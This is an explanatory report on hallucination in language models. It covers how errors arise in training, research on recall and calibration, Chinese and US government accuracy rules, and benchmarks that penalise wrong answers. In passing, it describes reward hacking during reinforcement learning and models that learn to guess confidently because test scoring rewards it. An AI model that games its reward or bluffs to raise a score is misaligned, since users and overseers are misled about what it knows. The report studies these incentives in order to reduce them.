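# Reducing factual errors in generative AI and keeping its answers consistent with scientific knowledge

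## What a factual error is and how a language model comes to make one

Generative AI systems produce text, images or other material in response to a request. Those that write text run on a language model, a program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to continue whatever text it receives. Such systems state false things as fluently as true ones. Most writers use the term "hallucination" for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, lists documented cases, including legal briefs that cited non-existent precedents and a reduced fare for bereaved passengers that no airline policy offered.

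Developers, regulators and researchers have devised measures to make these errors rarer. Judging them requires checking separately whether an answer is true, whether it agrees with accepted science, and whether the system stays open, meaning that it still answers, works within a user's premises and presents the range of views on unsettled questions. These checks are separate because a model that refuses every question makes no false statements but is useless, and one that repeats the majority view on every topic will mislead users wherever that view is only a guess.

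### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer x₁ … xₙ to a question q is therefore a product:

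p(x₁ | q) × p(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | q, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model completing "The capital of Australia is" gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.80 and "Sydney" 0.15. If the software picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, about 15 runs in 100 will name Sydney. No step in this process checks the sentence against the facts, so the model continues from "Sydney" as it would from any other word, and may add a plausible date on which Sydney became the capital. Always choosing the most probable token would remove the variation between runs, but when that token is wrong, the answer would be wrong every time.

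The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes a model's knowledge as statistical associations between tokens, stored in those parameters. The model has no separate table of facts that an editor could correct line by line.

### What training stores and what it changes

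Developers set a model's parameters in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The 32-billion-parameter version was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text, followed by shorter stages on selected material. A model acquires most of what it stores about the world during this training, including false claims in the text.

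The later stages of training took about nine days for the first release and turned a program that continues documents into one that answers requests. The developers first fine-tuned the model on about 2.25 million requests and model responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built on an earlier Olmo model, describes this step as next-token prediction again, now on pairs of prompts and responses. The developers then trained the model on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from a second model that imitates human preferences or from a fixed rule, such as a check that a sum is right. Either kind of score can lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

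This later training improved Olmo 3's reasoning far more than its recall of facts. Its score on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 66.2 after fine-tuning to 78.1 after the longest run of reinforcement learning. Its score on PopQA, which tests recall of facts, rose from 33.1 to a peak of 37.0, then fell to 30.9. Repeated runs of PopQA typically differ by less than 0.2 points, so noise does not explain the fall. However, the developers aimed much of this training at mathematics, code and instruction following, and a reward aimed at facts might improve recall more.

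A language model starts making confident errors at the same time as it starts acquiring knowledge. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace and employer. The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Their performance then stalled before they began to link particular people to particular facts. From that point they also gave confident wrong answers about people who had never appeared in training, though they were less confident than about people who had. This difference might help detect errors from inside a model.

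When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the models on new people, performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies back in recovered part of the lost performance. The models had only 44 million parameters and were trained on artificial text, so the timings may not carry over to commercial systems, but the result is consistent with developers' reluctance to update a model's facts by fine-tuning.

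A model can answer a question wrongly even when it has encoded the relevant fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually reproduce it from the text before it in the original article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, including two that reversed the fact, such as asking which band first played at a particular club instead of where Oasis played its first show. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models at the time of the tests, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. The strongest models still failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answered immediately.

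Performance was worst on rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from obscure ones, but it directly recalled only 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded obscure ones. The models did as well on reversed questions as on direct ones when they only had to pick the answer from a list. *The Future of Facts* (2026) likewise finds that the abilities to recall and to recognise a fact emerge at different points in training.

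Letting a model write out intermediate steps before it answers cut the recall failures to 11–12%. It is less clear whether such reasoning helps in general. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models trained for long reasoning hallucinated more than the models they started from, perhaps because an early mistake carries through the chain. Calderon and colleagues studied single facts from an encyclopedia, where a long chain of reasoning has few opportunities to go wrong.

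### The world, the document and the other answers

Factuality means that a model's statements are true. Faithfulness means that its output agrees with the document or instructions it received, whether or not these are true. Consistency means that its answers agree with one another when a question is reworded or repeated.

Suppose a student pastes in a page from a 1940 biology textbook and asks what it gives as the number of human chromosomes. The page gives 48, which biologists accepted until the 1950s. The model answers 46, which is the correct number. That answer is factual but unfaithful, because the student asked about the page. The student rewords the question twice and gets 48 and then 44, so the model is also inconsistent. If it had answered 48 every time, it would have been faithful and consistent, but the number would still be wrong for human cells.

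Inconsistency is easy to overlook because a single answer cannot reveal it. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) uses the term "factual instability" for output that varies with the prompt, the run or the context, and warns that a model with a lower headline hallucination rate can still be unreliable on some factual questions.

Writers also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the word both to conflicts with world knowledge and to text that is unfaithful to the prompt. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for output that departs from the model's training data or the supplied text. Under this narrower definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 makes a factual error if it now names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, but it does not hallucinate, because its data supported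 the answer. The distinction is useful because the two kinds of error need different remedies. Teaching a model to decline when unsure prevents it from inventing answers, but correcting the Tokyo error requires new information. One way to supply that information is retrieval, in which the system fetches documents when a question is asked so that the model can answer from them.

Anyone checking an answer against a document already has the standard of comparison, but checking it against the world requires first establishing what is true. Published error rates differ accordingly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives rates of 1.8–5.4% for the top 15 models on a news summarisation test, and 22–94% for 26 models on a test of 6,000 knowledge questions. The two scales are not comparable, because the knowledge test calculates its rate only over the questions that a model fails to answer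 correctly. A rate of 94% therefore means that the model guessed on nearly all of those questions, not that 94% of its answers were wrong.

### What it means to agree with science

Scientific consensus is the position that the great majority of relevant experts hold based on the evidence. Assessments, reviews and surveys of experts can establish what it is. In 1940, the consensus was that humans have 48 chromosomes, but the usual number is 46. The consensus is usually the best guide to the truth available to a non-specialist, but a system built to match it will also repeat its mistakes.

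How a model can agree with science depends on how settled the question is. The number of human chromosomes is an established finding, so a model should state it without qualification. Writing "some biologists believe" would misreport the science. The idea that dark matter consists of particles nobody has yet detected is a widely believed conjecture, so a model should present it as the leading idea and add that it hasn't been confirmed. How life began on Earth is an open question with no majority answer, so a model should set out the main hypotheses and the evidence for each. Presenting one of them as settled would be an error about the state of the science, even if that hypothesis later turned out to be true.

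A test for hallucination can miss this kind of error. Bang and colleagues do not count a controversial statement as a hallucination if the training data contains evidence for it, so a one-sided answer to an open question could pass.

### Counting errors and silences

A model abstains when it responds "I don't know" instead of giving an answer. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right and 40 wrong, while another abstains on 30 and gets 58 right and 12 wrong. A ranking that counts only right answers puts the first model ahead, even though it makes more than three times as many errors. Such rankings are part of the statistical explanation of why models guess.

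Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model is 80% confident in each of 50 answers, it is well calibrated when 40 of them are correct. If only 25 are correct, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. A model can be well calibrated without knowing much. For example, a model that is right half the time and always gives its confidence as 50% is perfectly calibrated.

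Long answers mix true and false statements, so researchers split them into atomic claims, single statements that a checker can test separately. Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true, and factual recall is the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes. (This differs from the recall from memory that Calderon and colleagues measured.) Suppose a subject has 20 relevant facts, and an answer makes ten claims, eight of them true and relevant and two false. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. If the answer kept only its four safest claims, and all four were true, its precision would rise to 100% but its recall would fall to 20%.

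The same trade-off occurs in real training. Wang and colleagues rewarded the model MiMo-7B for long answers in which every claim proved true when checked, and penalized it for answers with little content. On one test of open-ended questions, the share of true claims rose from 84.7% to 91.2%, while the average number of claims per answer fell from 23.3 to 15.9. These figures imply that false claims per answer fell from about 3.6 to 1.4, and true ones from about 19.7 to 14.5.

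### Where a measure can act

Measures to reduce factual errors apply at six points in building and using a model. Governments act on these points indirectly, by regulating the companies that control them.

- Training data: developers can remove false or poor text before the model learns from it, or add reliable text.
- Training reward: reinforcement learning can favour claims that survive a fact-check, and admissions of ignorance over wrong answers.
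- Retrieval: a system can fetch scientific papers when a question arrives and have the model answer from them.
- Internal signals: a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, can flag a claim as probably false.
- Instructions: a developer or user can tell the model in ordinary words to cite its sources, to abstain when unsure or to present several views.
- Scoring: the people who design the tests on which companies compare their models can make a wrong answer cost more than "I don't know".

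## Government rules on accuracy in China and the United States

China and the United States both have rules that call for accurate answers from AI systems and cite science as a guide. The Chinese rules cover generative AI services for the public, while the American rules cover only models that the federal government buys. Neither government has set a general minimum score for accuracy. Companies comply mainly by documenting their efforts to improve accuracy.

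### China's accuracy clause

China's current standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025). Government bodies, universities and companies including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek drafted it. They based it on the technical document *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), which the national committee for cybersecurity standards released in February 2024 (TC260, 2024).

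The two documents share an accuracy clause, numbered 5.2(b) in the 2025 standard. It requires providers to use "technical measures" to make output respond better to what users want, bring its content closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", and reduce errors. Providers can choose the measures, so cleaning training data, rewarding accurate claims during training or using retrieval would all qualify. The clause sets no baseline or target for these improvements.

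Clause 5.2(d) limits how far a provider can reduce false statements by making its model refuse more questions. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to elicit illegal or "unhealthy" content, and it must answer all others. The clause does not distinguish a refusal from an honest "I don't know". A provider that counted both as refusals would have a reason to train its model to guess.

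The rules on training data do little to keep out scientific errors. A provider must reject a data source if more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or unhealthy. But the standard defines those words mainly by a list of risks that omits scientific inaccuracy, so a website full of physics errors could pass. The rules for annotation, the labelling of examples for training, are stricter. Providers must give annotators instructions that lead to accurate and objective data, check a sample of each batch by hand, and redo the batch if they find inaccurate content.

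### How an assessor checks accuracy

Appendix A of the standard lists 31 safety risks in five groups, and Appendix B describes how to test for them. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group of risks | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
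| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the provider decides how to distribute the rest. Scientific accuracy comes under sensitive services, where the risk is content "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception". The appendix's examples of sensitive services are medical information, psychological counselling, financial information and automatic control. It is doubtful that this risk covers a general chatbot inventing the date of a battle. The group on socialist core values includes "false and harmful information", but that excludes harmless falsehoods.

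An assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank. At least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks, both when people judge them and when automatic tools do. If a bank has 2,000 questions, 20 of them on scientific accuracy, a draw of 1,000 would include about ten of those 20. A model that got them all grossly wrong but made no other mistakes would score about 99% and pass. A medical service would have good reason to include more than 20 such questions, but the standard does not require it to.

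The assessor checks the accuracy clause by reading the provider's internal rules, which must include accuracy requirements, and its technical plans, which must include measures to improve accuracy. Nobody has to test whether those measures worked. A provider that added retrieval to its chatbot could cite it as one of these measures even if the chatbot misread half of the documents it retrieved.

Refusals, by contrast, have numerical limits. The provider builds one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer, and the assessor draws at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer must cover topics including China's political system, culture, history, "heroic martyrs", gender, age, occupation and health. The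 test records only whether the model refuses, not whether its answers are true.

### Legal force and filing

Chinese national standards labeled GB/T are recommended, while those labeled GB are compulsory. The binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued in July 2023.

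The standard takes practical effect when providers file, which means registering their services with the authorities. Under TC260's 2024 document, a provider that files should assess its service against the requirements and submit a report. If it does the assessment itself, the people responsible, including its legal representative, must sign the report. A provider that fails some requirements can still submit a report, but it must explain each failure, and the overall conclusion is then that it has partially met the requirements.

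The 2025 standard also supports filing, according to its introduction, and serves as a reference for regulators and outside assessors. A provider that ignored it would probably have to convince the regulator another way. However, more of the new version is guidance. In 2024, the list of risks was in a "normative" appendix, which made it part of the requirements, and the limits on refusals were in the main text. Both are now in appendices marked "for reference", but the 90% pass rate and the accuracy clause remain in the main text.

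It is also uncertain how strictly the authorities apply the standard. In a note to its translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation's text, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models. Enforcement may matter less for the accuracy clause than for the rest of the standard, because the clause requires so little.

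### What "mainstream perception" may mean

Neither Chinese document defines "mainstream perception", which could mean the view of most experts, the belief of most people or the position that the authorities approve. These are the same for many questions, but not all. For example, many parents believe that sugar makes children hyperactive, but controlled trials have found no such effect. Whether a model should report the trial results or repeat the belief would depend on which meaning applies.

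The wording partly supports the expert reading, because the phrase comes directly after "common scientific knowledge" and the list of risks groups it with medical and financial services rather than with political content. But if the drafters meant only the view of scientists, the phrase is nearly redundant. They may have wanted to cover facts outside science, such as the dates of historical events or the rules of a sport. The list of risks also joins the two phrases with "or", so an answer that agrees with the science could still break the rule by contradicting what most people think.

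On political subjects, providers have a strong reason to take mainstream perception to mean the official position. A model must answer nearly all ordinary questions about China's political system and history, and its answers should contain none of the risks under socialist core values, which include harming "the national image" and undermining "social stability". The official position is therefore the safest answer, but an answer that agrees with mainstream perception in this sense may still be false. In its note on the 2024 document, CSET describes the guidelines on such questions as specific to China's tightly censored internet.

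There is a reasonable case for the clause. No regulator could list every fact that a model should get right, so a rule on accuracy has to refer to some outside body of knowledge, and established science is the best available for most factual questions. Leaving the choice of measures to providers also lets them adopt better methods as researchers develop them. There is also a case for not setting a pass mark, since providers write their own test questions and a pass mark for accuracy would reward those who wrote easy ones.

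The clause is weakest on unsettled questions. A model could present particle dark matter as fact and still conform to mainstream perception, and there is no mainstream view on the origin of life. The clause does not require a model to express uncertainty in either case. A regulator could fix part of this by having independent experts write the questions and by scoring how well answers reflect the strength of the evidence. Existing tests of agreement with scientific consensus could serve as a starting point.

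### "Truth-seeking" as a condition of sale

The American rules began in July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order states that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market, but it directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

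Under the truth-seeking principle, models "shall be truthful" when users ask for facts or analysis. They must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This last requirement suits open questions much better than China's clause does. For example, a model would comply by setting out the main hypotheses about the origin of life and stating that nobody knows which is right.

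"Scientific inquiry" is a less clear legal standard than China's common scientific knowledge, which is a body of results that an assessor could look up in a textbook. Inquiry is a process, and the order does not mention consensus. One official could read the phrase as requiring models to report what most scientists have concluded, while another could read it as requiring them to give more space to dissenters.

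Like the Chinese standard, the order ties truth to a political dispute. Its neutrality principle forbids models to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. The concern about accuracy has some basis, since the order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, in its images. But the order's description of DEI also covers "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which social scientists study. If an official asks a model what experiments have found about racial discrimination in hiring, the truth-seeking principle requires the model to report the findings accurately, but another official might regard the same answer as ideological.

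### What vendors must show

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies, turned the order into instructions. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, also known as memo M-26-04, told agencies to request four things from anyone selling them a language model:

- a policy on acceptable uses;
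- a summary document about the model, the system or its data, which often includes test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask what the developer did in training to affect factual accuracy, and how it instructed the model to respond when information is incomplete or contradictory. The agency can also ask for scores on tests of bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy, and for features that make the model cite its sources. It can also ask what the developer changed to comply with a foreign government's rules, so a company that adjusted its model to meet the Chinese standard might have to disclose this to an American agency.

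The memo does not specify a test or a minimum score. It applies to new contracts and, where practicable, existing ones, and it gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. It advises agencies to make the requirements "material", so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires in December 2027, two years after it was issued, unless OMB extends it.

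The requirements for truth-seeking also depend on the product. Vought gives the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for which truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality. Such a tool mainly needs to reflect the incident reports accurately, which an agency could test by comparing its summaries with the originals.

Agencies have written the principle into contracts in different ways. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* replaced the duty to be truthful with a requirement that a system be "oriented toward" factual and accurate output. The contractor must promise that it used reasonable processes, including evaluation on "appropriate benchmarks", and must document the subjects on which the system is less reliable. If the department finds repeated errors, the contractor must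 correct them at its own expense. The department can withhold payment or suspend features if the contractor fails to comply.

The Energy Department also wants its calls for bids to state minimum accuracy thresholds. It suggests no figures, but a contracting officer could set one for a particular use, such as requiring that at least 98 of 100 sampled summaries contain only claims found in the original. Such thresholds come closer to a test of accuracy than anything in the Chinese standard. The letter excludes the department's management and operating contracts, which cover most of its national laboratories, because the policy is difficult to apply to research and development.

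The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the guidance makes compliance with the White House's directives mandatory but lets each part of the department adapt the wording to the purchase and its risks. The guidance supplies three templates: a form for choosing which documents to request, instructions for bidders and language for the contract. Like OMB's memo, it accepts that a reseller may have less information about a model than its developer.

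### The dispute over the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, wrote the clause that drew the most public comment. According to the law firm Venable (2026), the first draft dates from 6 March 2026 and the revised one from 17 June. The March draft required contractors to "make commercial efforts to ensure" that their systems followed the principles. The June draft required them to "ensure" it, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block.

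No vendor could keep that promise if it meant that every answer must be true, since even the strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested often failed to recall facts they had encoded. Jenner & Block also warned that the draft made contractors responsible for AI companies that had no government contract and might not know they were supporting one. The software trade association BSA said the principles were infeasible to implement. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft.

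GSA relaxed the duty in the final version. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that prioritizes "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and the duty to acknowledge uncertainty remains. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that GSA had removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" and a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must tell the government within seven days about any change to a model that materially worsens the truthfulness of its answers. GSA also capped the cost of removing a system, which the executive order had placed on vendors. If the government ends a contract because the vendor broke its terms, the vendor is liable for no more than 25% of the value of the affected order.

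The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley writes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its usual purchasing regulations, and that a formal rulemaking will follow. The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only in its internal systems.

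GSA kept the right to run automated assessments of a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choice. The government can also suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems. The wording Will quotes does not specify how the assessments would measure truthfulness or what result would count as a failure, so a vendor cannot run the same check before signing the contract.

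Reactions to the final text were mostly favourable. In an interview with Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the principles with "Hallelujah". She considered the original requirement unworkable technically and as a contract term. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but thought parts of the clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

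Civil liberties groups worried more about how officials would use the remaining language. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supported testing models for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared that officials could label content they disliked as ideological and refuse to work with the company behind it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that an administration with a political agenda could also interpret the accuracy wording broadly, but he thought the shorter clause left less room for political pressure than the drafts had.

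A published accuracy test would reduce that discretion, because a vendor could cite its score. It would also restrict vendors, but under the order's Federal Register text, OMB must "avoid over-prescription" and give companies latitude in how they comply. GSA will have another chance to define truthfulness in the formal rulemaking, which will include a public comment period.

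## Scoring that makes a wrong answer worse than "I don't know"

Most of the tests on which AI companies compare their models give "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer, so a model can only gain by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a main reason why language models still state falsehoods with confidence. They prove that pretraining produces errors even when the training text contains none. They argue that later training fails to remove those errors because developers tune their models to do well on tests that reward guessing. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

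### Why pretraining produces errors

In their proof, Kalai and colleagues use a language model to label statements as valid or false. They show that a model that mislabels many statements must also write many false ones.

For each person, the plausible statements about their birthday consist of one valid date and 364 errors. A judge sees a mix of these statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half errors picked at random. The judge accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the total number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it.

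The judge accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. So if the judge accepts 10% of all errors, the model writes one of them more than 10% of the time.

The judge can also reject valid statements, because the model has given them too little probability. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements, taken together, the same total probability as they have in the training text. Each valid one can hold at most 1/|E| of that total, so most of it must belong to errors. Adding up the two kinds of mistake gives a lower bound:

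error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and the 2 appears because each kind of mistake affects only half of what the judge sees. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text. Pretraining makes δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

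The bound is close to zero for spelling, because a good model can judge almost perfectly whether a spelling is correct. It is close to 100% for birthdays that the training text never mentions, because the model can only guess whether a given date is correct and is wrong about half the time.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one person's from other people's. To estimate how many errors to expect on such facts, Kalai and colleagues count the facts that appear exactly once in the training text, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many more she has never seen. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in a training set are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of similar questions will be about people whose birthday the model has never seen. A model that answers them anyway will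 get nearly all of them wrong.

The exact bound is slightly lower. With s as the share of statements whose fact appears once and N as the number of statements, it holds with at least 99% probability that:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For s = 20% and N = 100 million, the second and third terms are about 0.5% and 1.5%, so the model's error rate is at least 18% minus δ.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training data is therefore mainly a sign of how many others are missing. A calibrated model could in principle remember every fact it had seen once, and Kalai and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can come close to the lower bound. Real models do worse, judging by the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found.

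The bound does not make hallucination inevitable. A program would never hallucinate if it looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, did sums with a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. Its δ would be large because it would not imitate its training text. Later training also moves a model away from pure imitation, so developers could use it to teach the model to abstain.

### Why later training leaves the guesses in place

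Under right-or-wrong scoring, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Even a random guess at a birthday averages 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

A review of ten popular tests found that nine use right-or-wrong scoring and give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair software. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

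OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows how scoring by accuracy alone can mislead. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini got 24% right, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

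The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not show that scoring caused o4-mini to guess. Kalai and colleagues did not train any models under different scoring rules, so their argument that tests keep models hallucinating is based on the incentive to guess and on how common such tests are.

### A penalty that matches a stated confidence

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a wrong answer costs k points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with probability p of being right then expects p − k(1 − p) points from answering. This is more than zero when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the test's designer sets k/(1 + k) equal to t, which gives:

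k = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 90% sure expects 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 points from answering, so it should answer. At 75% it expects exactly zero, and at 60% it expects to lose 0.6 points. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for this threshold as 2, but their own formula yields 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of the two models described earlier, which each faced 100 questions. The first got 60 right and 40 wrong, while the second got 58 right and 12 wrong and abstained on 30.

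| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that always answers | Score of the model that abstains on 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 46 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −50 |

At the highest threshold, even the cautious model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A model should abstain more often when errors carry a larger penalty, but it can do so only if it is told the penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore want each question to include the points at stake and an instruction to answer only above a stated confidence. A model that could judge its own chance of being right, and abstained whenever that chance fell below the threshold, would score as well as its knowledge allowed at every threshold. Testers could check whether a model does this by asking the same questions at several thresholds.

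India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers, as have some tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want to add such penalties to the tests that companies already compete on, including SWE-bench. Otherwise, they argue, a developer whose model abstains will gain on a few specialized tests and lose on all the others.

### AA-Omniscience

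AA-Omniscience is one test that penalizes wrong answers. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed any that were ambiguous. Each question has a short, exact answer that usually only an expert would know. One asks for the heat content of coal coke, a fuel made from coal, to one decimal place.

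Models answer from memory, without retrieval. Their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong, but do not mention a penalty or a threshold. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. In the coal question, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. The two main measures use these counts differently:

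net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (all questions − correct)

The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly.

When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although its accuracy was 36%. GPT-5 was more accurate, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it got more questions wrong than right.

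Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected others, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the new version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79% at its highest setting. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and the rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon also rounds to 4%.

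Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67%. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so the model answered 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, which is 12/21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

Results from the older version confirm this relationship between the measures. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, and 65.4% and 63.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5. The formulas give net scores of 67.2 − 0.726 × 32.8 = 43.4 and 65.4 − 0.636 × 34.6 = 43.4, which matches Artificial Analysis's report that the two models were level. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly but also guessed more often, and the two effects cancelled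 out.

The two rankings have different leaders because only the net score gives credit for knowledge. Fable 5.2 at different settings holds the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore scores at most 64, and its accuracy is at most about 66%. But it answers at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, compared with 12% for Fable. A user who can easily check an answer would probably prefer Fable, while one who cannot might prefer Gemini. A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge, and the small model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

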